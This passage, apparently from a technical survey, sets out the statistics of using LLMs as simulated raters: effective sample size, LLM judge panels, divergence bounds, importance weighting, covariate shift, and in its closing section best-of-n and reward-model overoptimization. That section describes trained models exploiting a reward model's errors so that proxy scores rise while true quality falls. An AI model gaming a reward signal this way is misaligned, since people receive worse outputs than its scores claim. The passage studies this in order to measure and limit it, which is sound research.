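Setups with history gained an average of 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and their explanations, gained 9.9 and 5.8 points. Explanations were the most useful addition, but they took about five times as long to collect as the logs. The logs made predictions worse, so copying more of a rater's real context into the prompt doesn't always help. He and colleagues suspect that raw clicks and timings are too indirect a sign of why someone made a choice.

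Using a different annotator's examples lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness, so the gains came at least partly from information about the individual. However, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts a person's own most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method predicted the right answer 36% to 37% of the time, barely better than a random guess among three options. Nobody rated the same pair twice, so we don't know the noise ceiling. The models are also old, and newer ones might make better use of the same history.

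### Four kinds of independence

Even with the right context, the number of answers can be misleading. "Independent data" can refer to at least four assumptions, which fail for different reasons:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Items are independent draws from the source of interest | Many items share a topic, template or conversation | The test covers less than the number of items suggests |
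| Raters are independent, given the item | Raters confer, or one person supplies many of the answers | Confidence intervals are too narrow |
| Simulated draws are independent | All draws share one model's errors | More draws give a more precise wrong answer |
| Successive answers are independent | An answer depends on earlier ones | Checks on single items miss patterns across items |

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a new survey question and the test questions are drawn independently from one distribution. Their guarantee for the new question requires this assumption. Testing a simulator on a hundred questions about immigration would provide little evidence of how well it predicts opinions on religion.

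Two raters' answers can be independent given the item even if both approve of a reply because it is excellent. Their answers are dependent if one rater copied the other, or if both learned the same unusual rule in training. Answers from the same rater are also dependent, since some people approve of nearly everything.

The usual correction is the design effect. If *n* answers have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. With independent answers it would be σ²/*n*. The effective sample size is therefore

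*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The same formula applies within each group when answers come in equal groups, such as 20 per person. Suppose we collect 738 answers, the number needed for a margin of 5 points in the last section, but each person supplies about 20 of them and *r* is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 738 answers give only as much precision as about 254 independent ones.

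Researchers can also calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole people instead of single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does this for two surveys in which 7.6% and 1.8% of respondents answered more than one of the questions used. The intervals hardly changed, as expected with so little overlap. The correction matters much more when everyone rates a whole batch of items, as in the study of 20-comment batches in the last section.

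### Why a thousand samples are not a thousand people

Suppose we ask a simulator the same question 1,000 times in separate conversations. The answers are independent draws from Q. In the running example, we would get about 60% approval, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 63%. This interval is good for Q but misses the human figure, which is 40%. A million draws would give a much narrower interval, still centered near 60%.

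Huang and colleagues compare an LLM to a call center with a hidden pool of people, picked at random from the population, where each query reaches one of them at random. If the pool has 20 people, then 1,000 queries reach each person about 50 times. We learn almost exactly what those 20 people think, but if each of them always gives the same answer, the standard error for the population's approval rate is still about 11 points. Even this comparison is generous to LLMs, because it assumes that the hidden people are a random sample.

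ReliMap's experiments show the same limit. For GPT-4.1 on party preference, the total variation distance was 0.23 with 10 simulated people, 0.17 with 100 and 0.16 with 250. Across the models and tasks, the distance mostly leveled off once there were 50 to 100 simulated people, whereas with real people it kept falling toward zero.

Repeated draws are also a poor substitute for separate judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven small and medium-sized open models whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times per item. In the half of their data with a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no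 number of repeated ratings would be equivalent to more than two independent ones.

Zhang and Martinez estimated how often the LLM accepted wrong answers, using a standard statistical model that assumes ratings are independent. The model's 95% confidence intervals missed the true rate, calculated from human labels, in all 42 settings. When the model allowed for correlation between ratings, its intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time on the balanced data.

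### Panels of different models

Using different models should help, because their errors may differ. How much it helps depends on *r*, the average correlation between the judges' errors. If *r* is 0.3, 32 judges count as 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.3), or about 3.1 independent judges. Even an infinite panel would count as only 1/*r*, or about 3.3, so more judges with the same average correlation would add very little.

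*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this calculation to nine judges from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Changing the wording of the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

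This measure is harsh because it also counts shared difficulty as dependence. An error means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, which every rater is more likely to do on a disputed item. When the paper applied the same formula to ten human labels per item, drawn independently from the human distribution, they counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three datasets. The LLM panel's score of 2.2 to 2.5 should be compared with this human result rather than with nine.

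### What 32 judges are worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the panel with the full distribution of human answers. The panel has 32 models from ten companies, and the three language tasks have 100 human labels per item. The panel's "error-matched size" is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would, on average, be as close to the human distribution as the panel's are.

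Let *hᵢ* be the human shares of each answer on item *i* and *pᵢ* the panel's shares. A random sample of *m* people has an expected squared error of J/*m*, where J is the average of 1 − Σ*hᵢ*² over items. If the panel's average squared error is E, its error-matched size is

ν = J / E, where E is the average of Σ(*pᵢ* − *hᵢ*)².

For the running example, J is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48 and E is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A panel with this gap on every item would have the same expected squared error as a random sample of six people, since 0.48/6 = 0.08.

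The real panels did worse:

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-matched size | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Estimated limit with more judges | 2.39 | 3.99 | 3.66 |
| Spectral size (variety of errors) | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |
| Effective votes, from the design effect | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |

SNLI uses the same sentence-comparison task as MNLI, and the αNLI task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. A different panel of 32 judges rated the toxicity of online comments and had an error-matched size of only 1.49.

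The spectral size measures how varied the judges' errors are, relative to those of random people. It is larger than the error-matched size because varied errors can still be large and may not cancel when we average the judges. The error-matched size is the one to use for estimating the human distribution.

The estimated limits assume that new judges would resemble the current ones, and a carefully chosen panel can exceed them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was more accurate, had more varied errors and was closer to the human distribution. The swaps replaced judges ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. On MNLI, the best five-judge panel had an error-matched size of about 2.5, larger than that of all 32 judges together. The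 researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

### Gaps across a sequence of answers

As with the depression questionnaire in the last section, a simulator can match the distribution of people's answers to each question and still produce unrealistic combinations of answers. Suppose half of people approve of two policies and the other half oppose both. A simulator that answers each question in a separate conversation, with no profile, might produce 50% approval for each policy. Half of its simulated people would then support one policy and oppose the other.

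The chain rule for KL divergence accounts for such errors. For a sequence of answers *y*₁ to *y*_T,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ E_P[KL(P(*yₜ* | *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁) ‖ Q(*yₜ* | *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁))], summed over *t* from 1 to T.

The divergence for the whole sequence is the sum of the divergences for each answer given the earlier ones, averaged over human histories. In the two-policy example, the first answer's divergence is 0 and the second's is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

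Small gaps add up over many answers. In the running example, one answer has a KL divergence of 0.081 nats. If a person answers 20 such questions and each has the same gap given the earlier answers, the total is 20 × 0.081 = 1.62 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation for the whole sequence to 0.90, which is a weak bound. If the answers are independent, the exact distance is 0.63, compared with 0.20 for a single answer, so an ideal classifier could identify the simulator 81% of the time from 20 answers and 60% of the time from one.

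Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.10 over 20 answers only if the average KL per answer is at most 0.001 nats. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, that is a gap of about 2 percentage points. This standard is stricter than necessary for a study that only needs the average approval rate, because the error in that average can't exceed the average gap per question. It matters more for studying how answers relate to each other.

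In the Lithuanian data, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the LLMs responded sensibly to some profile details. Changing an employee's role on the card moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. But the answers within each simulated questionnaire varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for real people. The simulated data also showed statistically significant results for four of seven indirect effects (where one attitude influences an outcome through another) that were absent from the human data.

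A single score combined six aspects of similarity. The best LLM scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula fitted to other employees' data scored 0.82. This simple statistical model reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers. The comparison is fairly damning for LLMs when human data already exist, although a copula can't predict answers to a question that nobody has asked people.

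Adding random noise is a poor way to make simulated people more realistic. *The Average Patient* compared the correlations between depression symptoms, after accounting for total scores, with those in a large population survey. The similarity was 0.53 to 0.77 for real samples and 0.13 to 0.61 for models. Adding enough independent noise to make the models' answers as varied as people's reduced their similarity to between 0.01 and 0.12.

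### When later contexts depend on simulated answers

Researchers often test a simulator by giving it a person's real earlier answers and asking it to predict the next one. In use, the simulator usually has to rely on its own earlier answers instead, so an early mistake changes the context for later answers.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they approve of a product, then asks only those who approve whether they would buy it. Out of 100 real people, 40 approve, and half of those, 20, say they would buy. If the simulator has 60 people approve and correctly has half of them say they would buy, it gets 30 instead of 20. The extra 10 come entirely from the error in the first question.

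Mistakes can also persist. Suppose people hold the same position through 20 answers, while the simulator has a 5% chance of switching at each answer and then keeps its new position. It is wrong only 5% of the time when given a person's actual earlier answers, but when it continues from its own answers, it will have switched in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of sequences by the end.

The chain rule still holds here, so the distance between whole sequences can be large even when each step looks accurate. But tests on human histories can't show how the simulator behaves after it switches, because no human history contains a switch. Simulated users in long conversations have the same problem, and there the other side's replies also depend on the simulator's earlier messages.

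A better test lets the simulator produce whole sequences and compares them with whole human sequences. The number of independent observations is then closer to the number of sequences than to the number of answers, so 50 conversations with 20 answers each may provide little more information than 50 independent observations. Researchers would also have to ask people to continue from simulated histories to find out whether the simulator behaves realistically after its own mistakes.

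## Changing from one distribution to another

The missing human histories are one case of a more general problem, in which the data come from one distribution and the question is about another. A change of measure connects the two by weighting each outcome according to how much more or less common it is in the distribution of interest than in the one that produced the data.

### The density-ratio identity

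Suppose we want people's average score on a test *f* but have only simulated answers. Let *r*(*y*) = P(*y*)/Q(*y*) be the density ratio. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(*y*) gives

E_P[*f*] = Σ P(*y*) *f*(*y*) = Σ Q(*y*) [P(*y*)/Q(*y*)] *f*(*y*) = E_Q[*r f*].

The human average of *f* therefore equals the average, over simulated judgments, of *f* times the density ratio. In the running example, the ratio is 2/3 for "approve" and 1.5 for "disapprove". If *f* is 1 for "approve" and 0 otherwise, the weighted simulated average is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which is the human approval rate.

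The identity requires overlap, meaning that Q gives some probability to every answer that P does. In the earlier survey question about same-sex relations, no weighting of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies could account for the 10% of people who chose the two options it never gave. Overlap only has to hold in one direction, because an answer that only the simulator gives has a ratio of 0 and drops out.

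### Answers and items

We can use the identity to move from the distribution of simulated answers to that of human answers, or from the distribution of items that people answered (the source) to that of items the simulator will answer (the target). Let S(*x*) be the probability of item *x* in the source and T(*x*) its probability in the target.

| | Answers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| We have samples from | The simulator, Q | The source, S |
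| We want to know about | People, P | The target, T |
| Density ratio | P(*y*)/Q(*y*) | T(*x*)/S(*x*) |
| Can we estimate the ratio without human answers? | No | Often |
| Main use | Limiting how wrong the simulator can be | Reweighting human data |

Many studies need both, because a simulator can be accurate on the source items but inaccurate on the kinds of items that are common in the target distribution.

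### Three limits on a rare answer

Let A be an event, such as "the answer threatens legal action". If we know how often the simulator produces A, each measure of distance gives a different limit on how often people produce it.

**Total variation.** This is the largest gap on any event, so

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q).

**Chi-squared.** Let 1_A be the test that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. By the identity, P(A) = E_Q[*r* · 1_A]. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of 1_A is Q(A). The average square of *r* is 1 + χ², because *r* averages 1 under Q and χ² is its average squared difference from 1. Therefore

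P(A) ≤ √((1 + χ²) Q(A)).

**A cap on the ratio.** If *r* never exceeds some number M, then replacing *r* with M in the identity gives

P(A) ≤ M · Q(A).

A yes-or-no question has no rare events on which to compare these limits, so suppose that everyone in the running example also writes a sentence explaining their verdict. Suppose also that, given the same verdict, simulated and human explanations have the same distribution. The density ratio then depends only on the verdict, so total variation is still 0.20, chi-squared is 0.167 and the ratio never exceeds 1.5. Let A be the event that an answer disapproves and threatens legal action, which happens in one in 10,000 simulated answers.

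| What we know | Limit on P(A) | People per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation is 0.20 | 0.2001 | 2,001 |
| Chi-squared is 0.167 | 0.0108 | 108 |
| The ratio never exceeds 1.5 | 0.00015 | 1.5 |

The true figure is 1.5 people per 10,000, because the ratio is 1.5 for every answer that disapproves. The total variation limit is about 20%, which is useless here, and it would still be about 20% if A were a one-in-a-billion event. When A becomes 100 times rarer, the chi-squared limit falls by a factor of 10 and the limit from the cap falls by a factor of 100. For common events, total variation does at least as well as the others. For example, the simulated approval rate is 60%, and the limits on the human rate are 80% from total variation, 84% from chi-squared and 90% from the cap.

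Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derive many such limits from a single fact, which is that reducing each answer to "in A" or "not in A" can't increase a divergence. Their version for chi-squared is

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √(Q(A)(1 − Q(A)) χ²).

This reduces the limit from 108 people per 10,000 to 42, the lowest that chi-squared alone can give. If the density ratio is about 42 on A and just below 1 everywhere else, chi-squared is exactly 0.167. That simulator would underestimate legal threats by a factor of 42 even though its total variation distance from people is only 0.004. Their limit based on KL divergence, which is 0.081 in the example, is about 190 people per 10,000.

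The cap gives by far the best limit, but it is also the strongest assumption, because a single obscure answer can violate it. Liu and colleagues prove another bound that allows for exceptions:

P(A) ≤ γ Q(A) + Σ max(P(*y*) − γ Q(*y*), 0), for any γ ≥ 0.

With γ = 1, the sum is the total variation distance. With γ = M, it is 0 and only the cap remains. If the ratio exceeds 1.5 only for answers that 0.1% of people give in total, then with γ = 1.5 the sum is at most 0.001 and the limit is 0.00115, or about 12 people per 10,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful it would be to miss A, but it is much better than any limit based on total variation.

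### Why we can't observe the ratio

The numerator of the density ratio for answers is the human probability, which the simulator is meant to estimate. If we knew that the ratio for "approve" was 2/3, we could multiply it by the simulator's 60% to get the human probability, 40%, and would not need a bound.

We can estimate the ratio reasonably well from human answers when the answer is common. A sample of 738 people would put approval between about 35% and 45%, and so the ratio for "approve" between 0.58 and 0.75. For free text, we can estimate the ratio with a classifier that separates human from simulated answers. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each and correctly gives an answer a probability *d* of being human, the ratio is *d*/(1 − *d*). For "disapprove", *d* is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.5.

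The ratio of the human rate to the simulated rate is hard to bound for rare answers. If none of 738 people threatens legal action, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.41% of people would. The simulated rate is 0.01%, so the ratio could be as high as 40. To lower that limit to 1.5, we would need about 20,000 people with no threats among them, but we would expect two threats from that many people even if the simulator were perfect.

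Researchers therefore usually assume a cap on the ratio rather than measure it. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory of reweighting likewise assumes that the ratio has a known cap or is known exactly. For simulated answers, such a bound shows how large the error could be if the simulator never underestimates the probability of any answer by more than a factor of M.

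### Reweighting items

The ratio for items is easier to find, because we can usually inspect both sets of items without asking anyone to rate them. Importance weighting uses it to turn results from the source into estimates for the target. For *n* source items with scores *fᵢ* and weights *wᵢ* = T(*xᵢ*)/S(*xᵢ*), the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *wᵢ fᵢ*, or Σ *wᵢ fᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ* if we know the weights only up to a constant.

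Suppose moderators want to use a simulator to predict whether people will approve of online comments. They tested it on a source distribution of mostly plain comments, but the target distribution has many more sarcastic ones.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Simulator's approval rate is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 5 points |
| Sarcastic | 20% | 60% | 3 | 30 points |

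The average error in the source is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. Applying the weights gives the correct average for the target, 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 × 30 = 20 points. The average error doubles even though the simulator is the same in both places. Moderators who didn't know which comments caused the errors could still use the cap. No weight exceeds 3, so the average error in the target is at most 3 × 10 = 30 points.

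Weighting has a cost in precision because a few items count for a lot. If all scores have the same variance, the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of

*n*_eff = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*² ≈ *n* / (1 + χ²(T‖S))

items from the target. In the example, chi-squared is 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.2 × (3 − 1)² = 1, so 1,000 source comments have an effective sample size of 500. This loss comes on top of any loss from dependent answers. If the moderators could choose their source, they would do better to match the target's mix from the start.

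Real text has far more than two types of item, and a comment's length, topic, language and tone can all change at once. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the ratio has to describe changes in every feature, even if only a few affect the answer. The paper proposes learning a smaller set of features that predict the answer and weighting by those alone. If comments in the target are longer but length doesn't affect approval, weighting by length reduces the effective sample size for no benefit. The risk is that the smaller set leaves out a feature that does affect the answer.

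### When overlap fails

Now suppose that 10% of the target consists of memes, which the source doesn't contain. The rest has the same mix as before, so plain comments make up 36% of the target and sarcastic ones 54%. The known part of the average error is 0.36 × 5 + 0.54 × 30 = 18 points. The simulator's approval rate for memes could be anywhere from 100 points too low to 100 points too high, so the overall error could be anywhere from 8 to 28 points, and more source data would not narrow this range.

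If we know the exact weights, we can see that a tenth of the target is missing from the source, because the weights average 0.9 there instead of 1. The usual calculations can hide this because they divide by the total weight. The estimate is then 20 points and the effective sample size is 500 per 1,000 comments, the same as if there were no memes.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that importance weighting can fail badly even when the effective sample size looks adequate. They reweighted one AI system's responses to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts to estimate how well other systems would score. Each item was a prompt with a response, and its weight was the probability that the new system would write that response divided by the probability that the old one would. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores in place of people.

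The raw weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual one. Smoothing them raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Smoothing could not add responses that the old system rarely wrote. Generating new responses from each system and scoring them with a calibrated LLM judge ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time.

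Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage. For each new system, they defined a region that contains 90% of its typical responses, and found that only 19% to 49% of the old system's responses fell inside for the systems that differed meaningfully from it. Their lower bound on the standard error of a weighted estimate is

(σ α / √(β*n*)) × √(1 + χ²),

where α is the new system's share of responses in the region, β is the old system's share, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the scores there, and χ² measures how much the two systems differ within the region. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.19, coverage alone only doubles the minimum error, since 0.9/√0.19 is about 2.1. The rest must have other causes, such as differences within the region or bad weights. There is direct evidence of bad weights. One of the "new" systems was a copy of the old one, so every weight should have been 1, yet the raw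 effective sample size was only 26% of the actual one.

### How many samples reweighting needs

The effective sample size is based on chi-squared, which can be enormous because of a few outcomes that hardly affect the result. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed usually depends on KL divergence instead. Let L = KL(T‖S), the average log weight of an item drawn from the target. If the log weights of most target items are close to L, then roughly

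*n* ≈ e^L

source items are both necessary and sufficient. More precisely, with *n* = e^(L+*t*) items, the expected error is at most

‖*f*‖ × (e^(−*t*/4) + 2√Pr(log *w* > L + *t*/2)),

where ‖*f*‖ is the root mean square of *f* in the target and the probability is for an item drawn from the target. With far fewer than e^L items, the weights themselves will probably average well below 1, so the method can't even recover the fact that probabilities sum to 1.

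For the plain and sarcastic comments, L is 0.38 and e^L is about 1.5, so the number of samples needed is hardly a constraint. It becomes a constraint when each item has many parts, because their KL divergences add up and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the sum. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with counts of coin flips, and we can adapt their example to conversations. Suppose each conversation has 100 messages, and each message independently contains a complaint with probability 50% in the source and 70% in the target. Each message contributes 0.082 nats, so a whole conversation has a KL divergence of 8.2 nats, and e^8.2 is about 3,700. By contrast, 1 + χ² is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, so under the formula for effective sample size, 2.8 million source conversations would be equivalent to one from the target.

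The figure of 3,700 samples is only a rough guide. More than half of the target conversations contain at least 70 complaints, but only about one in 25,000 source conversations does, so a sample of 3,700 would probably include none with that many. The log weights have a standard deviation of 3.9, which corresponds to a factor of about 50 in the number of samples. The theorem is most useful for showing that a plan is hopeless, such as one using 1,000-message conversations, where L is 82.

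*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) explains why total variation doesn't help in planning a sample. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the sample size it implies soon stops growing as two distributions move apart, while the sizes implied by KL and chi-squared grow without limit.

It is also hard to tell from a sample whether it is large enough. A common check is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the same data. In the coin-flip example, Chatterjee and Diaconis found that this estimate stayed fairly small up to a million samples, which falsely suggested that the answer was already accurate. The check fails because most of the variance comes from rare items with huge weights, which are usually missing from the sample.

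They propose looking instead at the largest weight's expected share of the total weight, and trusting the estimate only if that share is small, for example below 1%. This worked much better in their examples, but they also show how it can fail. Suppose half of the target consists of one type of item that makes up a millionth of the source. A sample of 1,000 source items would almost certainly contain none of that type. All the weights would be equal, so the largest would have a share of 0.1%, but the estimate would leave out half of the target. Researchers can't tell from a sample's weights what the sample is missing, so they also need to look at the target's items directly.

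### Covariate shift

Importance weighting changes the mix of items, but it keeps the answers that people gave in the source. It therefore relies on an assumption called covariate shift, which is that only the items differ between source and target, and people would answer any given item the same way in both:

P_S(*y* | *x*) = P_T(*y* | *x*) for every item *x*.

If the raters also differ, *x* can include their characteristics. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) weights ratings by the content and the rater together, so that ratings from young crowd workers can stand in for ratings from an older group of users. It also accounts for raters who drop out by dividing each weight by the probability that the rater finishes the task.

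Their experiments show that weighting can increase the error even on data built to satisfy the assumption. On conversations from the PRISM dataset, with GPT-5 supplying the "human" ratings on a scale of 1 to 100, the plain source average was wrong by 1.3 points and the weighted average by 25.5. On DICES, which has real human ratings of harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 4, weighting raised the error from 0.10 to 0.17. The 95% confidence intervals of the weighted averages contained the true value 0% of the time on PRISM and 7% on DICES. The large error on PRISM probably arose because the method did not divide by the total weight, which let badly estimated weights shrink or inflate every rating.

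A combined method did much better. It trained a model to predict human ratings, using simulated ratings as one of the inputs, and applied importance weights only to the model's errors. Its intervals contained the true value 93% of the time on PRISM and 86% on DICES. The method can work as long as either the weights or the predictions are good, but it still needs people to answer the same items in the same way.

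We can separate what weighting corrects from what it misses. If *a*_S(*x*) and *a*_T(*x*) are the average human answers to item *x* in the source and the target, the overall difference between the two settings is

Σ [T(*x*) − S(*x*)] *a*_S(*x*) + Σ T(*x*) [*a*_T(*x*) − *a*_S(*x*)].

Weighting corrects the first sum, and the covariate shift assumption is that the second is 0. Suppose people in the source approve of 70% of plain comments and 20% of sarcastic ones, or 60% overall. If 60% of the target's comments are sarcastic, the weighted estimate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. But if people in the target approve of 35% of sarcastic comments, the true figure is 49%. The estimate is 9 percentage points too low, and collecting answers from more people in the source would not correct it.

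### How the assumption breaks

One cause is context that nobody recorded. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested the assumption on two projects, covering 680 studies at 65 sites, in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they used one site's results to predict the other's, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment. These laboratories were trying to run identical experiments, so the assumption is even less safe for a simulator tested on crowd workers and then used to predict the views of hospital patients.

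In the same study, Jin and colleagues measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations and found that the unexplained shift in answers was usually no larger than the visible shift in participants' characteristics. A researcher could use the visible shift as a rough limit on the unexplained one. Jin and colleagues caution that this limit applies to settings that differ in many small, accidental ways. It may not apply when someone deliberately changes who is recruited, for instance from university students to middle-aged people. Such changes are common when people put simulators to a new use.

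The choice of *x* can also break the assumption. Suppose an LLM judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones in both settings. If half of the answers in the first setting are correct, 82% of those the judge approves are correct. If only a tenth are correct in the second, the figure falls to 33%. The probability that an approved answer is correct differs between the settings even though the judge's error rates don't, so a researcher can't use the verdict as the only feature in *x*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that some standard corrections for judges' errors fail for this reason.

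Finally, the mix of items can change how people answer each one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumors in scans. When targets became rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their decision threshold moved by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly.

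Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment described in *When experience does not promote expertise*, people sorting dots into blue and purple started to call some purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar but small effect on which symptoms people count as mental illness. The direction of the shift seems to depend partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift toward missing targets when people learned after each answer whether they were right, while the shift toward calling too many things targets has appeared in sorting tasks without feedback.

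A similar problem arises in content moderation. If half of the comments in a test set are toxic but only 2% are in real use, the same rater may judge the same comment differently in the two settings, and weighting the test answers would not correct for this. In principle, we could restore the covariate shift assumption by including in *x* everything the rater has already seen. But a run of 50 harmless comments has a 36% chance of occurring in real use and a chance of about one in 10^15 in the test set, so the two distributions would barely overlap. Adding more context to *x* makes the assumption more plausible but reduces the overlap.

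Asking people about some items in the new setting tests the assumption directly. In the sarcasm example, about 235 answers from the target would give an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point error. Landesberg and Narayan ran this kind of check on their calibrated judge, again with GPT-5 in place of people. The judge passed for three systems and failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose responses GPT-5 scored 0.31 lower on average than the judge had predicted. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest also comparing predicted and actual scores separately for items with low, medium and high predicted scores.

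## Training a model against a simulated rater

A check on new items stays valid only while the items stay the same, and training changes them. When a developer trains a model on a simulator's scores, the items are the model's own outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. Some of these outputs score high because the simulator is wrong, so errors that were too rare to matter when the developer measured the gap can become frequent. In the earlier example of online comments, the target happened to contain more of the sarcastic comments that the simulator misjudged, whereas in training the simulator's own errors help determine which outputs become common.

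### Choosing the best of *n*

The simplest way to optimize against a simulator leaves the model itself unchanged. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of outputs have a flaw that makes people reject them but makes the simulator prefer them to all others, and the simulator matches people exactly on the other 99%. The average gap for a single output is then only 1 point. But the best of 16 is a flawed output unless all 16 are free of the flaw, which gives a probability of

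1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 0.149, or about 15%.

The cap on the density ratio from the last section gives nearly the same figure. An output can be chosen only if it appears among the *n* draws, and the chance that it appears is at most *n* times its chance in a single draw. The ratio therefore can't exceed *n*, which is 16 here, so the limit is 16 × 1% = 16%.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance of returning a flawed one | Limit from the density ratio |
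|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 16 | 15% | 16% |
| 64 | 47% | 64% |
| 256 | 92% | 100% |

The cap holds even for flaws that nobody has identified, because choosing the best of *n* outputs can multiply the average gap by at most *n*. Total variation again gives a much looser bound. If no scores are tied, the total variation distance between a single output and the best of 16 is about 0.78, so this bound only limits flawed outputs to 79%.

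Developers usually measure how far training has moved a model by its KL divergence from the original. For best-of-*n*, this is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 1.84 nats when *n* is 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be much lower. For example, a model with only two equally likely outputs can't diverge by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

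A limit on KL is also much weaker than the cap. If we know only that a trained model is within 1.84 nats of the original, up to 55% of its outputs could be flawed. This matters for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights and has no built-in cap like *n*.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

In RLHF, the simulated rater is usually a reward model, which is trained to predict people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against one. Because human comparisons would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized against those smaller models with best-of-*n* and with reinforcement learning.

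The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL,

and α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. A developer who spends four times the ideal amount of KL therefore loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem.

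More recent work puts a limit on how much additional comparisons can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible reply as having an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. If a share *p* of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, a developer with *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* can raise the average true score by at most

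σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

When *p* is 1%, the limit from the data is 3.26σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ for a million, so collecting 100 times as many labels raises the limit by only 37%. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because real reward models use what they learn from one reply to score similar ones. But a curve of the same shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a large reward model.

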